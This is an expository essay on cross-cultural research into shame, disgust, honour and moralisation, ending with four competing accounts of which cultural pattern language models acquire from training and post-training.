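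Kirchner, Boiger and colleagues (2017), in *Humiliated fury is not universal*, first tested this with diary entries from 31 American and 55 Japanese students. Among the Americans, each extra point of shame about an incident went with 0.26 points more anger at someone else, while the Japanese entries showed no reliable connection. Because the sample was small and the two groups had written about different incidents, the researchers then gave the same ten stories, five from each country, to 110 Americans and 128 Japanese. In one American story, a mother tells her daughter on graduation day that she isn't proud of her.

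Shame was again linked to anger among Americans, whichever country the story came from. Japanese students showed no such link in the Japanese stories, but a clear one in the American stories, about as strong as the Americans' own. The researchers suggest that American stories of shame more often involve somebody else's behaviour, like the mother's, which gives a reader someone to be angry with. If so, part of the difference between the countries comes from what tends to happen to people in each, and a Japanese student who encounters an American kind of humiliation can respond much as an American would.

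The finding counts against the idea that shame leads to anger wherever people feel it. It is compatible with Sznycer and his colleagues' theory that ashamed people turn aggressive only under some conditions. Both studies measured whether the two emotions occurred together, so neither can show that shame turned into anger.

The same ten stories also produced the following average ratings of shame, on a scale from 0 to 6.

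| Students | Shame in American stories | Shame in Japanese stories |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.31 | 1.88 |
| Japanese | 2.76 | 3.53 |

A researcher who had used only the American stories would have concluded that Americans are more prone to shame than Japanese people, and one who had used only the Japanese stories would have concluded the opposite. Anyone who tests a language model with stories from only one country faces the same problem.

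These figures also fit poorly with the old division between "shame cultures" and "guilt cultures". The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict made famous the idea that Japan is a shame culture, where people behave well because they fear others' judgement, while people in Western guilt cultures answer to their own conscience. Kirchner and colleagues reject the label for Japan because it presents shame as especially painful there, whereas they think Japanese people find it useful and relatively bearable. The American students were also familiar with shame, and Sznycer's team found that shame followed local opinion in the United States just as it did elsewhere.

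The contrast also relies on a line between shame and guilt that people may not draw in the same place everywhere. Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018) describe research by the anthropologist Daniel Fessler in California and in Bengkulu, Indonesia. Californians connected shame closely with guilt in the experiences they described and the synonyms they gave, but people in Bengkulu did not. Kollareth and colleagues add that the usual translations of "shame" in Spanish and in Malayalam, a language of southern India, may lack the moral sense of the American word. An American who says she is ashamed often means that she did something wrong, while someone who uses the Malayalam word may mean only that people thought badly of her.

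### How disgust spreads from food to conduct

Small children will put almost anything into their mouths, and they don't show full disgust until they are about five to seven years old. Haidt, Rozin and colleagues (1997), in *Body, Psyche, and Culture*, conclude that children have to learn a good part of it from the people around them. This suggests that culture shapes even disgust, which seems the least likely of these emotions to vary between cultures, since faeces and rotting meat are dangerous everywhere.

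In their account, the sense of contamination begins with food and then extends to other things. Many Americans dislike the idea of wearing a stranger's clothes, even washed ones, and dislike it more if the stranger was a murderer. Americans also call corpses, wounds and unusual sex disgusting, perhaps because these remind them that they are animals. Finally, they use the same word for racists, hypocrites and people who abandon their elderly parents.

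Haidt and colleagues argue that people already had a powerful way of rejecting bad food, including nausea and the urge to wash, and that societies reused it to teach children which acts and people to avoid. They compare this to the way evolution adapts an old organ to a new purpose. If they are right, this response starts out much the same everywhere, but each society can extend it differently.

Words in French, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Bengali and several other languages link foul substances with bad conduct, which suggests that "disgusting politician" is not merely an English figure of speech. An Israeli woman explained the Hebrew word *go-al* by describing body parts after an accident, then a politician she disliked, then someone eating what he had picked from his nose. An undergraduate interviewed five Hopi people in Arizona, and four of them said that dead bodies, incest, aggression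 and disregard for the environment made them feel sick.

They also asked 24 students in Chicago to list three events that had disgusted them, and 20 students in Hiroshima to do the same for *ken'o*, the Japanese equivalent. About a quarter of the answers in both cities concerned things like cockroaches and excrement. Most of the rest concerned social life, at 70% in Chicago and 61% in Hiroshima. The Americans mostly named cruelty and bigotry, such as massacres in the news or children teasing homeless people, while the Japanese named everyday friction and their own failures. One had received harsh criticism of his driving, and another had not found his name on the list of people who had passed an exam.

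Haidt and colleagues think these answers reveal different threats to the self, with Americans fearing that human life might have no special dignity and Japanese people fearing that they might not fit in. This is a bold conclusion to draw from 44 students. Still, the lists are better evidence about noticing than most questionnaires, because the students had to think of the events themselves, while a participant can hardly miss a slight that a researcher describes.

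Another explanation for the exam is that *ken'o* doesn't mean quite what "disgust" means. Failing an exam sounds more like a cause of shame or self-loathing. If Japanese speakers use the word for those feelings too, the lists reflect a difference in what the two words mean as well as in what sickens people.

Dolichan Kollareth and James Russell, psychologists at Boston College, have studied this problem in India and argue that "disgust" has no exact equivalent in Hindi or Malayalam. English speakers used the word for reactions to both unclean substances and immoral acts, while Hindi and Malayalam speakers used its usual translations mainly for immoral acts. Speakers of all three languages associated one facial expression with filth and another with wrongdoing. English may therefore have a single word for two reactions that its speakers can tell apart.

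*The Words for Disgust in English, Korean, and Malayalam Question Its Homogeneity* reports a study of 30 speakers of each language. Speakers of all three languages gave much the same ratings to stories about anger, fear and sadness, but not to those about disgust. The English word covered bad tastes, germs, blood, sex and immorality, a wider range than its Korean or Malayalam translation.

Even in English, asking people about "disgust" is a poor way to ask about revulsion. *Disgust*, a textbook chapter, reproduces results from Robin Nabi, who asked people to write about a time they had felt a particular emotion. Only 25% of those asked about "disgust" chose a subject such as vomit, blood or insects, compared with 92% of those asked about being "grossed out". Much of what English speakers call disgust at other people's behaviour may just be strong disapproval.

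Rozin claimed that people respond to violations of divinity with disgust, but his situations could not test this properly because most of them contained something rotten. In *Disgust and the Sacred*, Kollareth and Russell wrote some stories about a violation of something sacred with no source of infection, and others about a source of infection with nothing sacred involved. They gave the stories to American and Indian participants in studies of 160 and 240 people. Other research of this kind has gone against Rozin's claim. In one comparison, people found violations of autonomy more disgusting than impure acts that carried no health risk, such as wearing a sweater that had belonged to Adolf Hitler.

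Haidt's broader observation still holds, since people in many places do speak of filth and wickedness in similar terms. But the dispute makes it unsafe to conclude that they all feel the same emotion about both. A language model that learns mostly from English will learn a single category that covers both, and it could easily apply that category in a Hindi conversation where the speaker means something narrower.

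### Insults and honour

Turkey is a useful test of whether anger is simply typical of Western individuals and shame of close-knit societies, as comparisons between the United States and Japan can suggest. Relationships with family and neighbours matter a great deal in Turkey, as they do in Japan, but people are also concerned with honour, a good name that depends on others' respect and that its owner must defend. Shame can protect honour by keeping people from disgracing themselves, and anger can protect it by answering an insult. In Japan, people are more concerned with keeping face, which shame helps them do but anger does not.

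In *Defending honour, keeping face* (2014), Boiger, Mesquita and two colleagues tested this with 563 students. Turkish students thought situations were more common if they provoked stronger anger or shame, while Japanese students thought so only for shame. The results also varied within each country, depending on whether the situation involved someone close and whether the main character was a man or a woman. So dividing societies into individualist and collectivist is too crude to predict which emotions people will expect to encounter. However, the Turkish students disagreed with each other about how often shameful situations occur, so it is uncertain whether they shared a view.

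Honour also shows why a list of forbidden acts cannot capture what people find outrageous. Dungan and Young discuss Rand Abdel-Qader, a 17-year-old in Basra, Iraq, whose father killed her in 2008 after someone saw her talking with a British soldier. The police reportedly congratulated him on restoring his family's honour. Dungan and Young point out that the same officers would not have praised him for killing one of them. Their judgement of a killing depended on who had killed whom and on the relationship between the two.

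*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports the best-known experiments on honour. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the northern or southern United States. In a corridor, a man secretly working for the researchers bumped into each student and swore at him. Observers judged that most northerners were more amused than angry, while most southerners were more angry than amused. The southerners were also more likely to think that the insult had damaged their reputation for manliness. In further experiments, insulted southerners showed larger rises in testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol, and behaved more aggressively towards other people afterwards.

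These experiments avoid several weaknesses of the other studies. The insult really happened, the participants spoke the same language and attended the same university, and the hormone measurements did not depend on self-reports. The experiments are good evidence that upbringing can change how strongly a man reacts to an insult, as well as what he says about it. But they are 30 years old, and young men who leave the South to study in Michigan may not be typical southerners.

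They are also weaker evidence about what people notice than about how they react. The northerners knew that a stranger had sworn at them, and most found it funny, whereas the colleague at the dinner table never noticed a slight.

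## Being bothered by an act and judging it wrong

Suppose another guest at the dinner was as annoyed as the niece. She thought the young man was rude to wave the plate away, and it still bothered her on the way home. But if asked whether he had done wrong, she would say that what he eats is up to him. Unlike the niece, she doesn't moralise the refusal.

Cultures could therefore differ in what people react to, in what they believe about the facts, or in what they conclude from a reaction. Most of the studies of shame, anger and disgust described so far measured reactions. Elliot Turiel and Richard Shweder argued about the other two possibilities, and one of their examples was a widow who eats fish.

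### The widow and the fish

Turiel holds that particular rules vary between cultures, but that moral rules everywhere concern harm, justice or rights. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, describe how he thinks children come to recognise them. When a girl pushes a boy off a swing, other children can see that it hurts him, so they judge it wrong in any country, even one where adults allow it. A boy who wears jeans to a school with a uniform has also done something wrong, but children see this as breaking a convention and say it would be fine at a school with different rules. In his account, acts that mainly affect the person who does them are nobody else's business. Researchers have found that children distinguish morality from convention in Nigeria, Korea, the Virgin Islands and the mainland United States.

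In 1987 Shweder and two colleagues published a study of Bhubaneswar, a town in eastern India. They asked Brahmins and low-caste people about food, clothing and the roles of men and women, as well as about harm and injustice. The Indian groups, including children, treated these practices as obligations for everyone, whereas Americans thought some were only conventions. For example, a local rule that forbids widows to eat fish looks arbitrary to Americans. The researchers concluded that people in Bhubaneswar had little or no use for the idea of a mere convention.

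Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Americans were missing some information. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans also think it is wrong to insult one's husband, so they might object too if they believed the same about fish. On this view, the two societies share a morality of harm but disagree about the effects of eating fish. Likewise, if the niece forgave the young man because he was fasting, her morality would be unchanged.

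The reply is a good one, but it is hard to tell whether people hold the rule because of the belief or the reverse. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* discusses another of Shweder's examples, a son who eats chicken soon after his father's death. Brahmins thought this would keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which sounds like harm. Yet when they explained why it was wrong, they talked about polluting the soul and defiling the body, so a researcher could use the same interviews to support either side.

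Turiel and his colleagues also criticised Shweder's method. His American participants had called fewer things conventions than the Americans in Turiel's studies did, so Shweder's questions may have discouraged that answer in both countries.

### Stories meant to offend without hurting anyone

Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to avoid both problems. They used Turiel's style of interview, and they wrote stories in which nobody gets hurt but which they expected to offend both Brazilians and Americans:

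- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy.
- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately on the mouth in a secret hiding place.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket, then cooks and eats it.

They interviewed 180 adults aged 19 to 26 and 180 children aged 10 to 12. The children did not hear about the chicken. Equal numbers came from a richer and a poorer group in each of three cities: Philadelphia, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and Recife in its poorer north-east. The richer adults were university students. The interviewers found the poorer adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, at a night school in Recife, and among maids, gardeners and other manual workers in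 Porto Alegre.

After each story the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether anyone should stop or punish the person who did it. Participants then imagined one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and said whether both customs were OK or one was bad. People who called one custom bad were universalising their judgement, meaning they thought the act wrong whatever the local custom.

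The table gives the average percentage of the five stories for which adults gave each answer.

| Adults | Someone hurt | Would bother me | Stop or punish | Wrong in every country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40% | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, richer | 41% | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51% | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 35% | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34% | 73% | 63% | 63% |
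| Philadelphia, richer | 28% | 65% | 19% | 14% |

The acts would bother the Philadelphia students 65% of the time and the poorer adults in Recife 61% of the time. But the students wanted to stop or punish only 19% of the acts, compared with 63% for the Recife adults. They thought 14% of the acts were wrong in every country, compared with 70% for the Recife adults. None of the students would have stopped or punished the woman who cut up her flag, but 63% of the Recife adults would have. The students were often bothered by acts they wouldn't stop or punish, like the guest who was annoyed on the way home but thought the refusal was the young man's own business.

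Haidt and colleagues chose the stories to offend in both countries, so the similar reactions don't show that people everywhere react to the same things. Answers to a single question about being bothered also don't show whether people felt disgust, indignation or embarrassment. The comparison is much better evidence about what people conclude from a reaction than about what provokes it.

Haidt and colleagues also checked how often participants' answers about whether an act was wrong in every country matched their answers about whether it bothered them and whether it hurt someone. In seven of the 12 groups, including all the poorer ones, participants moralised most of the acts. Their judgements matched their answers about being bothered in 70% of cases and about hurt in 56%. The university students and the richer Philadelphia children were mostly permissive, and their judgements matched their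 answers about being bothered in 55% of cases and about hurt in 66%.

The researchers think these groups differ in what they accept as a reason to condemn an act. The permissive groups condemn an act only if they see a victim, however revolting they find it. People in the other groups can condemn an act "because that's disgusting" or because you're not supposed to do it. The story about the brother and sister fits this explanation. It was the only one in which most adults saw some possible harm, and 57% of the Philadelphia students would have stopped or punished the pair, far more than for any other story. But only 17% of the Philadelphia students thought such kissing wrong in every country.

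### Class and city

Among adults, class mattered much more than city. Averaged over the three cities, the poorer adults judged 66% of the acts to be wrong everywhere, and the richer adults 23%. The difference between the strictest and the most permissive city was only about 10 percentage points. The Philadelphia students had more in common with students in Brazil than with poorer people who lived near their campus. Haidt says in *Cultural Psychology*, a page about his research, that he did not expect this.

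The children's answers were different.

| Children | Stop or punish | Wrong in every country |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 97% | 93% |
| Recife, richer | 85% | 82% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 58% | 86% |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 42% | 58% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 69% | 72% |
| Philadelphia, richer | 34% | 25% |

Among the children, the difference between cities was at least as large as the difference between classes. Richer children in Recife were nearly as strict as poorer ones, and far stricter than richer children in Philadelphia. The claim that class matters more than country therefore applies only to the young adults. Children also moralised more than adults, although the interviewers had first taught them that some foreign customs are fine. University may have made the Brazilian students more permissive, or permissive people may be more likely to go there. The study can't distinguish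 between these explanations because it did not follow anyone over time.

Class also overlaps with race, religion and education. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones were Black, and most of the poorer group were Baptists, unlike the richer group. But in Porto Alegre, everyone was white and nearly everyone was Catholic, and the poorer adults still universalised more than twice as often as the students. Neither race nor denomination can explain that difference, although education might.

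These results are another reason to suspect that student surveys such as Scherer's make countries look more alike than they are, since students in different countries may share a permissive morality. "American" and "Brazilian" are also poor names for a moral pattern, because young adults within each country gave opposite verdicts on the same acts.

### Could respondents have seen a hidden victim?

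Turiel could reply that the people who condemned these acts thought somebody suffered from them. Haidt and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis using only cases in which a participant had said both that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. The poorer Recife adults still judged the act wrong everywhere in 76% of these cases, compared with 10% for the Philadelphia students. They said it should be stopped or punished in 65% of cases, compared with 16% for the students. If beliefs about harm had caused these gaps, removing the cases where people reported harm should have narrowed them, but both grew.

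That check depends on the question "Is anyone hurt?", which *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) argues was too narrow. "Hurt" suggests injury or wounded feelings rather than other kinds of harm, especially to someone who has just heard about a boy falling off a swing. "Anyone" suggests a living person, so a participant who thought the act harmed God, a soul or the community might still have answered no. Asking separately about being bothered may also have implied that being bothered didn't count as being hurt.

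The criticism's argument about the English word "hurt" does not apply directly to the Brazilians, who heard the question in Portuguese. Some participants also mentioned unusual victims despite the word "anyone" in the question. They said that the dead mother's spirit might suffer when her son broke his promise, or that cutting up the flag harmed the country. A few even said that it harmed the flag. But others may have had similar beliefs and not thought to mention them. According to Shweder's interviews in India and some Christian teaching, people can harm souls and the natural order, and the interviewers in the 1993 study did not ask about these directly.

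The same critique suggests that offence may itself be a harm. Participants had to imagine watching each act, so those who condemned it may have felt that it harmed them. But the Philadelphia students rarely condemned the acts, even though the acts bothered them at least as much as the poorer Recife adults. The critique suggests that Western students may have absorbed a legal tradition in which offence generally doesn't count as harm. If so, the two groups still draw different conclusions from the same reaction, because they differ in what they count as harm.

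Some of the stories were also flawed. Most adults did not find the flag or the broken promise offensive, and most saw possible harm in the kissing. The promise is a particularly poor example of a harmless act, since many people would say the son wronged his mother even if she never found out. The dog and chicken stories are better tests, and the groups disagreed about those too. Of the poorer Recife adults, 60% thought eating the dog was wrong in every country, compared with 7% of the Philadelphia students.

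### When harm is an afterthought

People sometimes see harm in an act even when they are told it caused none. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, gave 94 psychology students at the University of Kent stories about necrophilia, consensual incest and eating a steak grown from human cells. In one version of each story, the act had no bad consequences. The students rated its effect on other people from 1, much more benefit than harm, to 9, much more harm than benefit. The average was 6.07, reliably above the midpoint of 5. Angrier students saw more harm, but disgust made no difference once the researchers controlled for anger.

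This supports the suspicion that participants in such studies imagine victims. But Turiel's explanation also requires that people perceive harm first and condemn the act because of it. To test whether this is the order, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla gave another 194 students a story about a scientist. In some versions she ate human flesh, and in others she did nothing taboo. Half the students had to remember a seven-digit number while they answered, which left them less attention for working out reasons. The rest had to remember only the number 1.

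Among students who heard a harmless version, those with attention to spare tended to think that eating the flesh violated other people's rights. Those remembering the long number did not, but they were just as angry and disapproved just as much. A third experiment gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that people often think of the harm afterwards, to justify anger they already feel.

Haidt and colleagues had suspected something similar in 1993. One child said, hesitantly, that the woman shouldn't clean with the flag because it might clog the drain.

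The Kent experiments don't show that all beliefs about harm are excuses. Most of the participants were young women at one English university, where people may expect to have to name a victim when they condemn something. People in Bhubaneswar, by contrast, held their belief about widows and fish before any researcher asked them for a reason. Their ancestors may have invented it to justify the rule, but someone who grows up with it can sincerely think that the widow is doing harm.

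The 1993 results therefore favour Shweder over Turiel but do not settle the matter. Differences in belief could explain the rule about fish, but they explain less convincingly why some people would punish a family for eating its dog. Those people say that nobody was hurt, and they live in the same city as students who find the meal just as unpleasant.

### Responses to everyday offences

People's views on whether an act is wrong don't always match their views on whether someone should stop or punish it. Across all the harmless stories, 14% of answers were that the act was wrong everywhere but should not be stopped or punished, and 12% were the reverse. In the story of the schoolboy without a uniform, 60% of adults thought someone should stop or punish him, but only 17% thought what he did was wrong in every country. Answers about whether someone should stop an act therefore partly reflect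 views on when it is right to interfere.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) surveyed 22,863 people for *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*. Participants read or watched ten scenarios, including someone wearing headphones at a funeral and someone taking too much of a shared resource. They rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid them in future or do nothing.

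In nearly every country, the worse people thought the behaviour was, the more appropriate they found all three punishments. The link was strongest for angry remarks, with an average correlation of −0.77 between how acceptable people found the behaviour and the remark, and weakest for avoidance, at −0.39.

However, the response with the highest average rating was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. People in richer countries tended to rate gossip as more appropriate and physical confrontation as less so. If the niece says nothing to the young man but tells all her cousins about him, she may be following a local rule about how to punish rudeness. The convenience samples may not represent whole countries, but students and non-students in the same country differed much less than people in different countries did.

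People also seem to learn such rules from one another. Participants in Quebec at first preferred to do nothing about violations of social norms, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. After watching others punish more, they chose to punish more often.

A later survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), on which Eriksson also worked, is more relevant to the dispute between Turiel and Shweder. It covered 25,422 people in 90 societies and 15 ordinary behaviours, such as singing, in ten settings, such as a bus. Some participants chose what a disapproving person's main objection would be, for example that the behaviour was vulgar or inconsiderate. The researchers compared societies where people put care for individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity with societies where people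 gave those three more weight.

The two sets of societies agreed almost perfectly on which behaviours were vulgar and which were inconsiderate, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.92. People in both considered kissing at a job interview vulgar and laughing loudly in a library inconsiderate. But people in the more individualistic societies minded vulgar behaviour less and inconsiderate behaviour more. Like the adults in Recife and Philadelphia, the two sets of societies differed more in how much an objection mattered to them than in what they found objectionable.

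The agreement may be less complete than those correlations suggest. Each correlation combines answers from dozens of societies, so disagreement in one society would hardly change it. The researchers also supplied the list of objections, and even the young man's colleague could probably have chosen "inconsiderate" from a list.

### A test that could settle it

A better test would look for people who condemn an act but believe it harms nothing. Interviewers would have to ask separately about living people, the dead, gods, souls and the community, in the participants' own terms. *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* recommends working with experts on the culture for this reason. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as harm. If they treat every condemnation as proof that the participant saw harm, no result could count against Turiel.

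They would need to be just as careful about what counts as a moral judgement. Turiel, Haidt and many philosophers look for judgements that apply everywhere, but *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* argues that people gain from condemning an act only if those around them condemn it too. We would then expect moral judgements to follow the views of local people and authorities. Someone could be outraged by an act at home and not mind it abroad, and if we relied on the question about two countries, we would wrongly class that outrage as a matter of convention.

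Researchers in Bhubaneswar could begin with residents who doubt that fish affects desire. Turiel's account implies that these residents would see little wrong with a widow eating it, while Shweder's implies that many would still object. But these residents may have had more schooling, and the Philadelphia students' answers suggest that schooling could make them more permissive for other reasons. The researchers would therefore have to vary the facts as well, perhaps by describing a widow who eats fish, feels no desire and does nothing that could offend her husband's spirit. They would also have to check that participants believed the story, since the students in Kent saw harm in stories that described none.

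## Four accounts of the pattern a language model acquires

A language model might train on text from both Bhubaneswar, where many people think it is wrong for a widow to eat fish, and Philadelphia, where people generally see nothing wrong with it. There are four accounts of whose view the model follows when someone asks about a widow's meal. It may apply the Western pattern that dominates its training text. It may have learned many patterns and follow whichever one the question suggests. Post-training may have given it a pattern that belongs to no society. Or its answers may vary so much with the wording of the question that it has no stable pattern.

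Researchers have argued for versions of all four accounts, mostly based on tests of values, opinions or general knowledge. Applying their arguments to shame, disgust and indignation therefore requires a further inference. Most of the models they tested are also several generations old.

### A Western default

The most direct work on emotion is *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, by Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023). They argue that speakers of different languages use emotion words differently, even when a dictionary treats the words as equivalent, and that the way multilingual models learn from English-centred text pulls other languages' words towards their English translations. They conclude that a model writing in Japanese still handles emotion in a Western way.

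The pull comes from how these models represent each phrase, as a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. Similar phrases lie close together. Wikipedia covers the same topics in many languages, so training on it tends to bring a phrase and its translation together. Some developers go further and train a model to put an English sentence and its translation at the same point. The model then cannot record that a Chinese speaker might use a different phrase where an English speaker would say "I feel frustrated".

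Havaldar and colleagues tested this with 271 emotion words. They measured how far each emotion lay from the others in English and in a second language, then correlated the two sets of distances. The average correlation between English and Japanese was 0.055 when each language had its own model, and 0.485 within XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. The difference may partly arise because different teams built the single-language models from different text. But the English-only model's distances correlated at 0.758 with XLM-RoBERTa's English distances, while the Japanese-only model's correlated at 0.332 with XLM-RoBERTa's Japanese distances. We would expect this if Japanese had moved towards English in the multilingual model.

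Havaldar and colleagues also asked GPT-4 questions, including how it would feel to turn down a neighbour's food. They concluded that in Japanese it answers "as an American fluent in Japanese but unaware of Japanese culture or values". Only eight volunteers judged the answers, two for each language. The researchers acknowledge that they treated language and culture as the same thing, although Spain and Mexico share a language and differ in much else.

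*Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues, supports the same conclusion with tests of thinking. It reports that models perform most like people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, and that the resemblance declines with cultural distance from those societies, with a correlation of −0.70.

A Western default matters more where cultures differ more. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) suggests that a model skewed towards WEIRD text may still be accurate about largely universal processes, including some basic emotional ones. Such a model could learn the rough ranking of shameful faults that Sznycer and his colleagues found in most places. But if Boiger and Mesquita are right that Japanese people value shame, the model could give a Japanese student bad advice by treating her shame as something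 to get rid of.

### Many patterns

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a model's training text comes from writers with different values and backgrounds. They argue that any prompt, however neutral it looks, provides context that puts the model into some perspective, so the values in an answer belong to that perspective and not to the model as a whole. The word "superposition" comes from quantum physics, where a particle can be in several states until someone measures it.

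Their evidence is that the perspective changes easily. They had ChatGPT answer questionnaires about values after short conversations on unrelated subjects. Its answers favoured indulgence more after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar. Such changes were often much larger than those psychologists have found in people over eight years of early adulthood.

This shows that context matters, but not that the model has learned any real society's pattern. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for that. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, as an American might, but it correctly answers green when the question is about pumpkins in Japan.

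Veselovsky and colleagues also changed a model's answers without naming a country. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for prompts with and without local context. They then added the difference between the two averages to its activations while it answered new questions. The answers moved towards the local culture, which strongly suggests that the model already had local knowledge that ordinary questions didn't bring out.

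However, the knowledge was about things like names, cities and customs. A model could have learned that guests in some country should accept food and still not flag it when a user describes a dinner where a guest refused. The young man's colleague could likewise learn the niece's rule and still miss breaches of it. Kovač and colleagues also found cultural values harder to control than personal ones. They scored 16 models on how far naming certain values in an instruction raised them above the others, with 0 meaning no effect. The best score for personal values was 0.68, but no model scored above 0.28 for cultural values.

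Which pattern the context selects matters only to the extent that groups differ in what provokes shame and anger. The richer and poorer Brazilians Haidt studied disagreed so much that an instruction to answer as a Brazilian may be too vague to select one pattern.

### An assistant's own pattern

The pattern might instead come from the people who turn a model into an assistant. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, point out that developers have far more control over this stage than over pretraining. They decide who rates the replies, which questions the raters see and who writes the example answers, and they don't have to make these choices representative of any society. The assistant could therefore have a mixture of concerns that no population shares. For example, it might notice a guest's allergy more readily than his insult to someone's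 aunt.

Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that it changed whose survey answers the models resembled. This is good evidence for the premise, but not for the conclusion that the assistant resembles nobody, because the models moved towards American opinion, relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The finding suggests that post-training is a second cause of a Western default.

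Other findings fit the conclusion better. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries were very similar, fell near the middle of almost every scale, and differed markedly from the human data. Atari and colleagues also describe models' responses to psychological measures as an outlier compared with people's responses worldwide. Neither finding shows that post-training is responsible, since a model that had learned little about a country might also answer near the middle.

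*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog, explains how post-training could have this effect. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Such a character might have definite tastes without being typical of any country, as the narrator of a novel can.

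Raters can't change all of a model's preferences, though. Ryan and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human raters. It ranked countries much as Americans do, but the chatbot trained on its scores did not adopt the ranking. The researchers suggest that post-training doesn't change a model's preferences on subjects it doesn't cover. If so, and raters never saw a question about refused food, the assistant's response to such a question would still come mainly from pretraining.

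An assistant's own pattern would matter even if people everywhere felt shame and indignation at the same things, because the assistant could differ from all of them, perhaps especially in moralising. If raters prefer replies that leave people to make their own choices, the assistant could end up like the Philadelphia students, who were bothered by many acts but would have stopped or punished few.

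### No stable pattern

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that there is a pattern to explain. They say that researchers who describe a model's cultural values usually assume that its answers stay the same when only the presentation of a question changes, that its values on one subject predict its values on others, and that it can adopt a culture's values on instruction. They tested five leading models and found that none of these assumptions held in general. Reversing the order of the possible answers often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. They conclude that much of what researchers attribute to a model is a product of the test.

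Khan and colleagues re-examined a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The original question allowed no neutral answer. When Khan and colleagues added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries, and when they removed it, a ranking reappeared. The answers depended heavily on the options, but this doesn't make the ranking meaningless, because a forced choice can also reveal a leaning that a person would conceal with a neutral answer.

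The failure to predict one value from another is also weak evidence that models lack a pattern, because it would equally show that people lack one. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on one or two cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, and this was as true of human answers as of the models'. They also say that their results do not make tests of cultural values "fundamentally invalid".

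Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that the prompt helps to create a model's outputs, which are "not fixed answers waiting inside the model". In 2022 she asked Google's LaMDA about family in several nearly equivalent ways, and its answers differed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

Evidence from models' internal activations counts against the more extreme versions of this view. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models and found distinct patterns of activation for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These patterns emerged in pretraining, and post-training changed some of them. When the researchers strengthened one, the model's moral judgements shifted predictably. Models therefore seem to have some stable moral concepts. But a model could detect a violation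 of sanctity in every wording of a question and still rate its seriousness differently from one wording to the next.

If people nearly everywhere condemn theft, the training text should be mostly consistent about it. We would then expect a model's answers to vary less about theft than about refusing an offered plate of food, and to vary most on subjects where cultures differ.

### What each account predicts

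The researchers do not make a prediction for every case, but their arguments imply the following.

| Situation | Western default | Many patterns | Assistant's own pattern | No stable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question suggests no culture | A Western pattern | The pattern that best fits the wording, often a Western one | A mixture that matches no society | Depends on the format of the question |
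| The user writes in another language | Little change | A shift towards that language's speakers, if the language is a strong enough cue | Little change | Changes in no consistent direction |
| The prompt names a nationality | A Western outsider's idea of that people | A shift towards that people's own pattern | A partial shift, with the assistant's habits still visible | Erratic changes that bring the answers no closer to that people's |
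| Developers add local text to the training | The default moves towards the local pattern | The local pattern becomes more accurate and easier to bring out | Little change unless post-training changes too | Better answers only to questions like those in the text |
| The user repeats or rewords the question | The same pattern | The same pattern, unless the new wording suggests another context | The same pattern | Different answers, sometimes by as much as countries differ |

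Some of these accounts can be true together. Veselovsky and colleagues argue that models have an English-centred default but also contain other patterns, which naming a country can bring out. Havaldar and colleagues' results fit this view, since volunteers found the models' answers more appropriate when an English prompt said "You live in Japan" than when the same question came in Japanese. Marks and colleagues combine many learned patterns with an assistant's own pattern, since they think post-training selects from characters the model already has.

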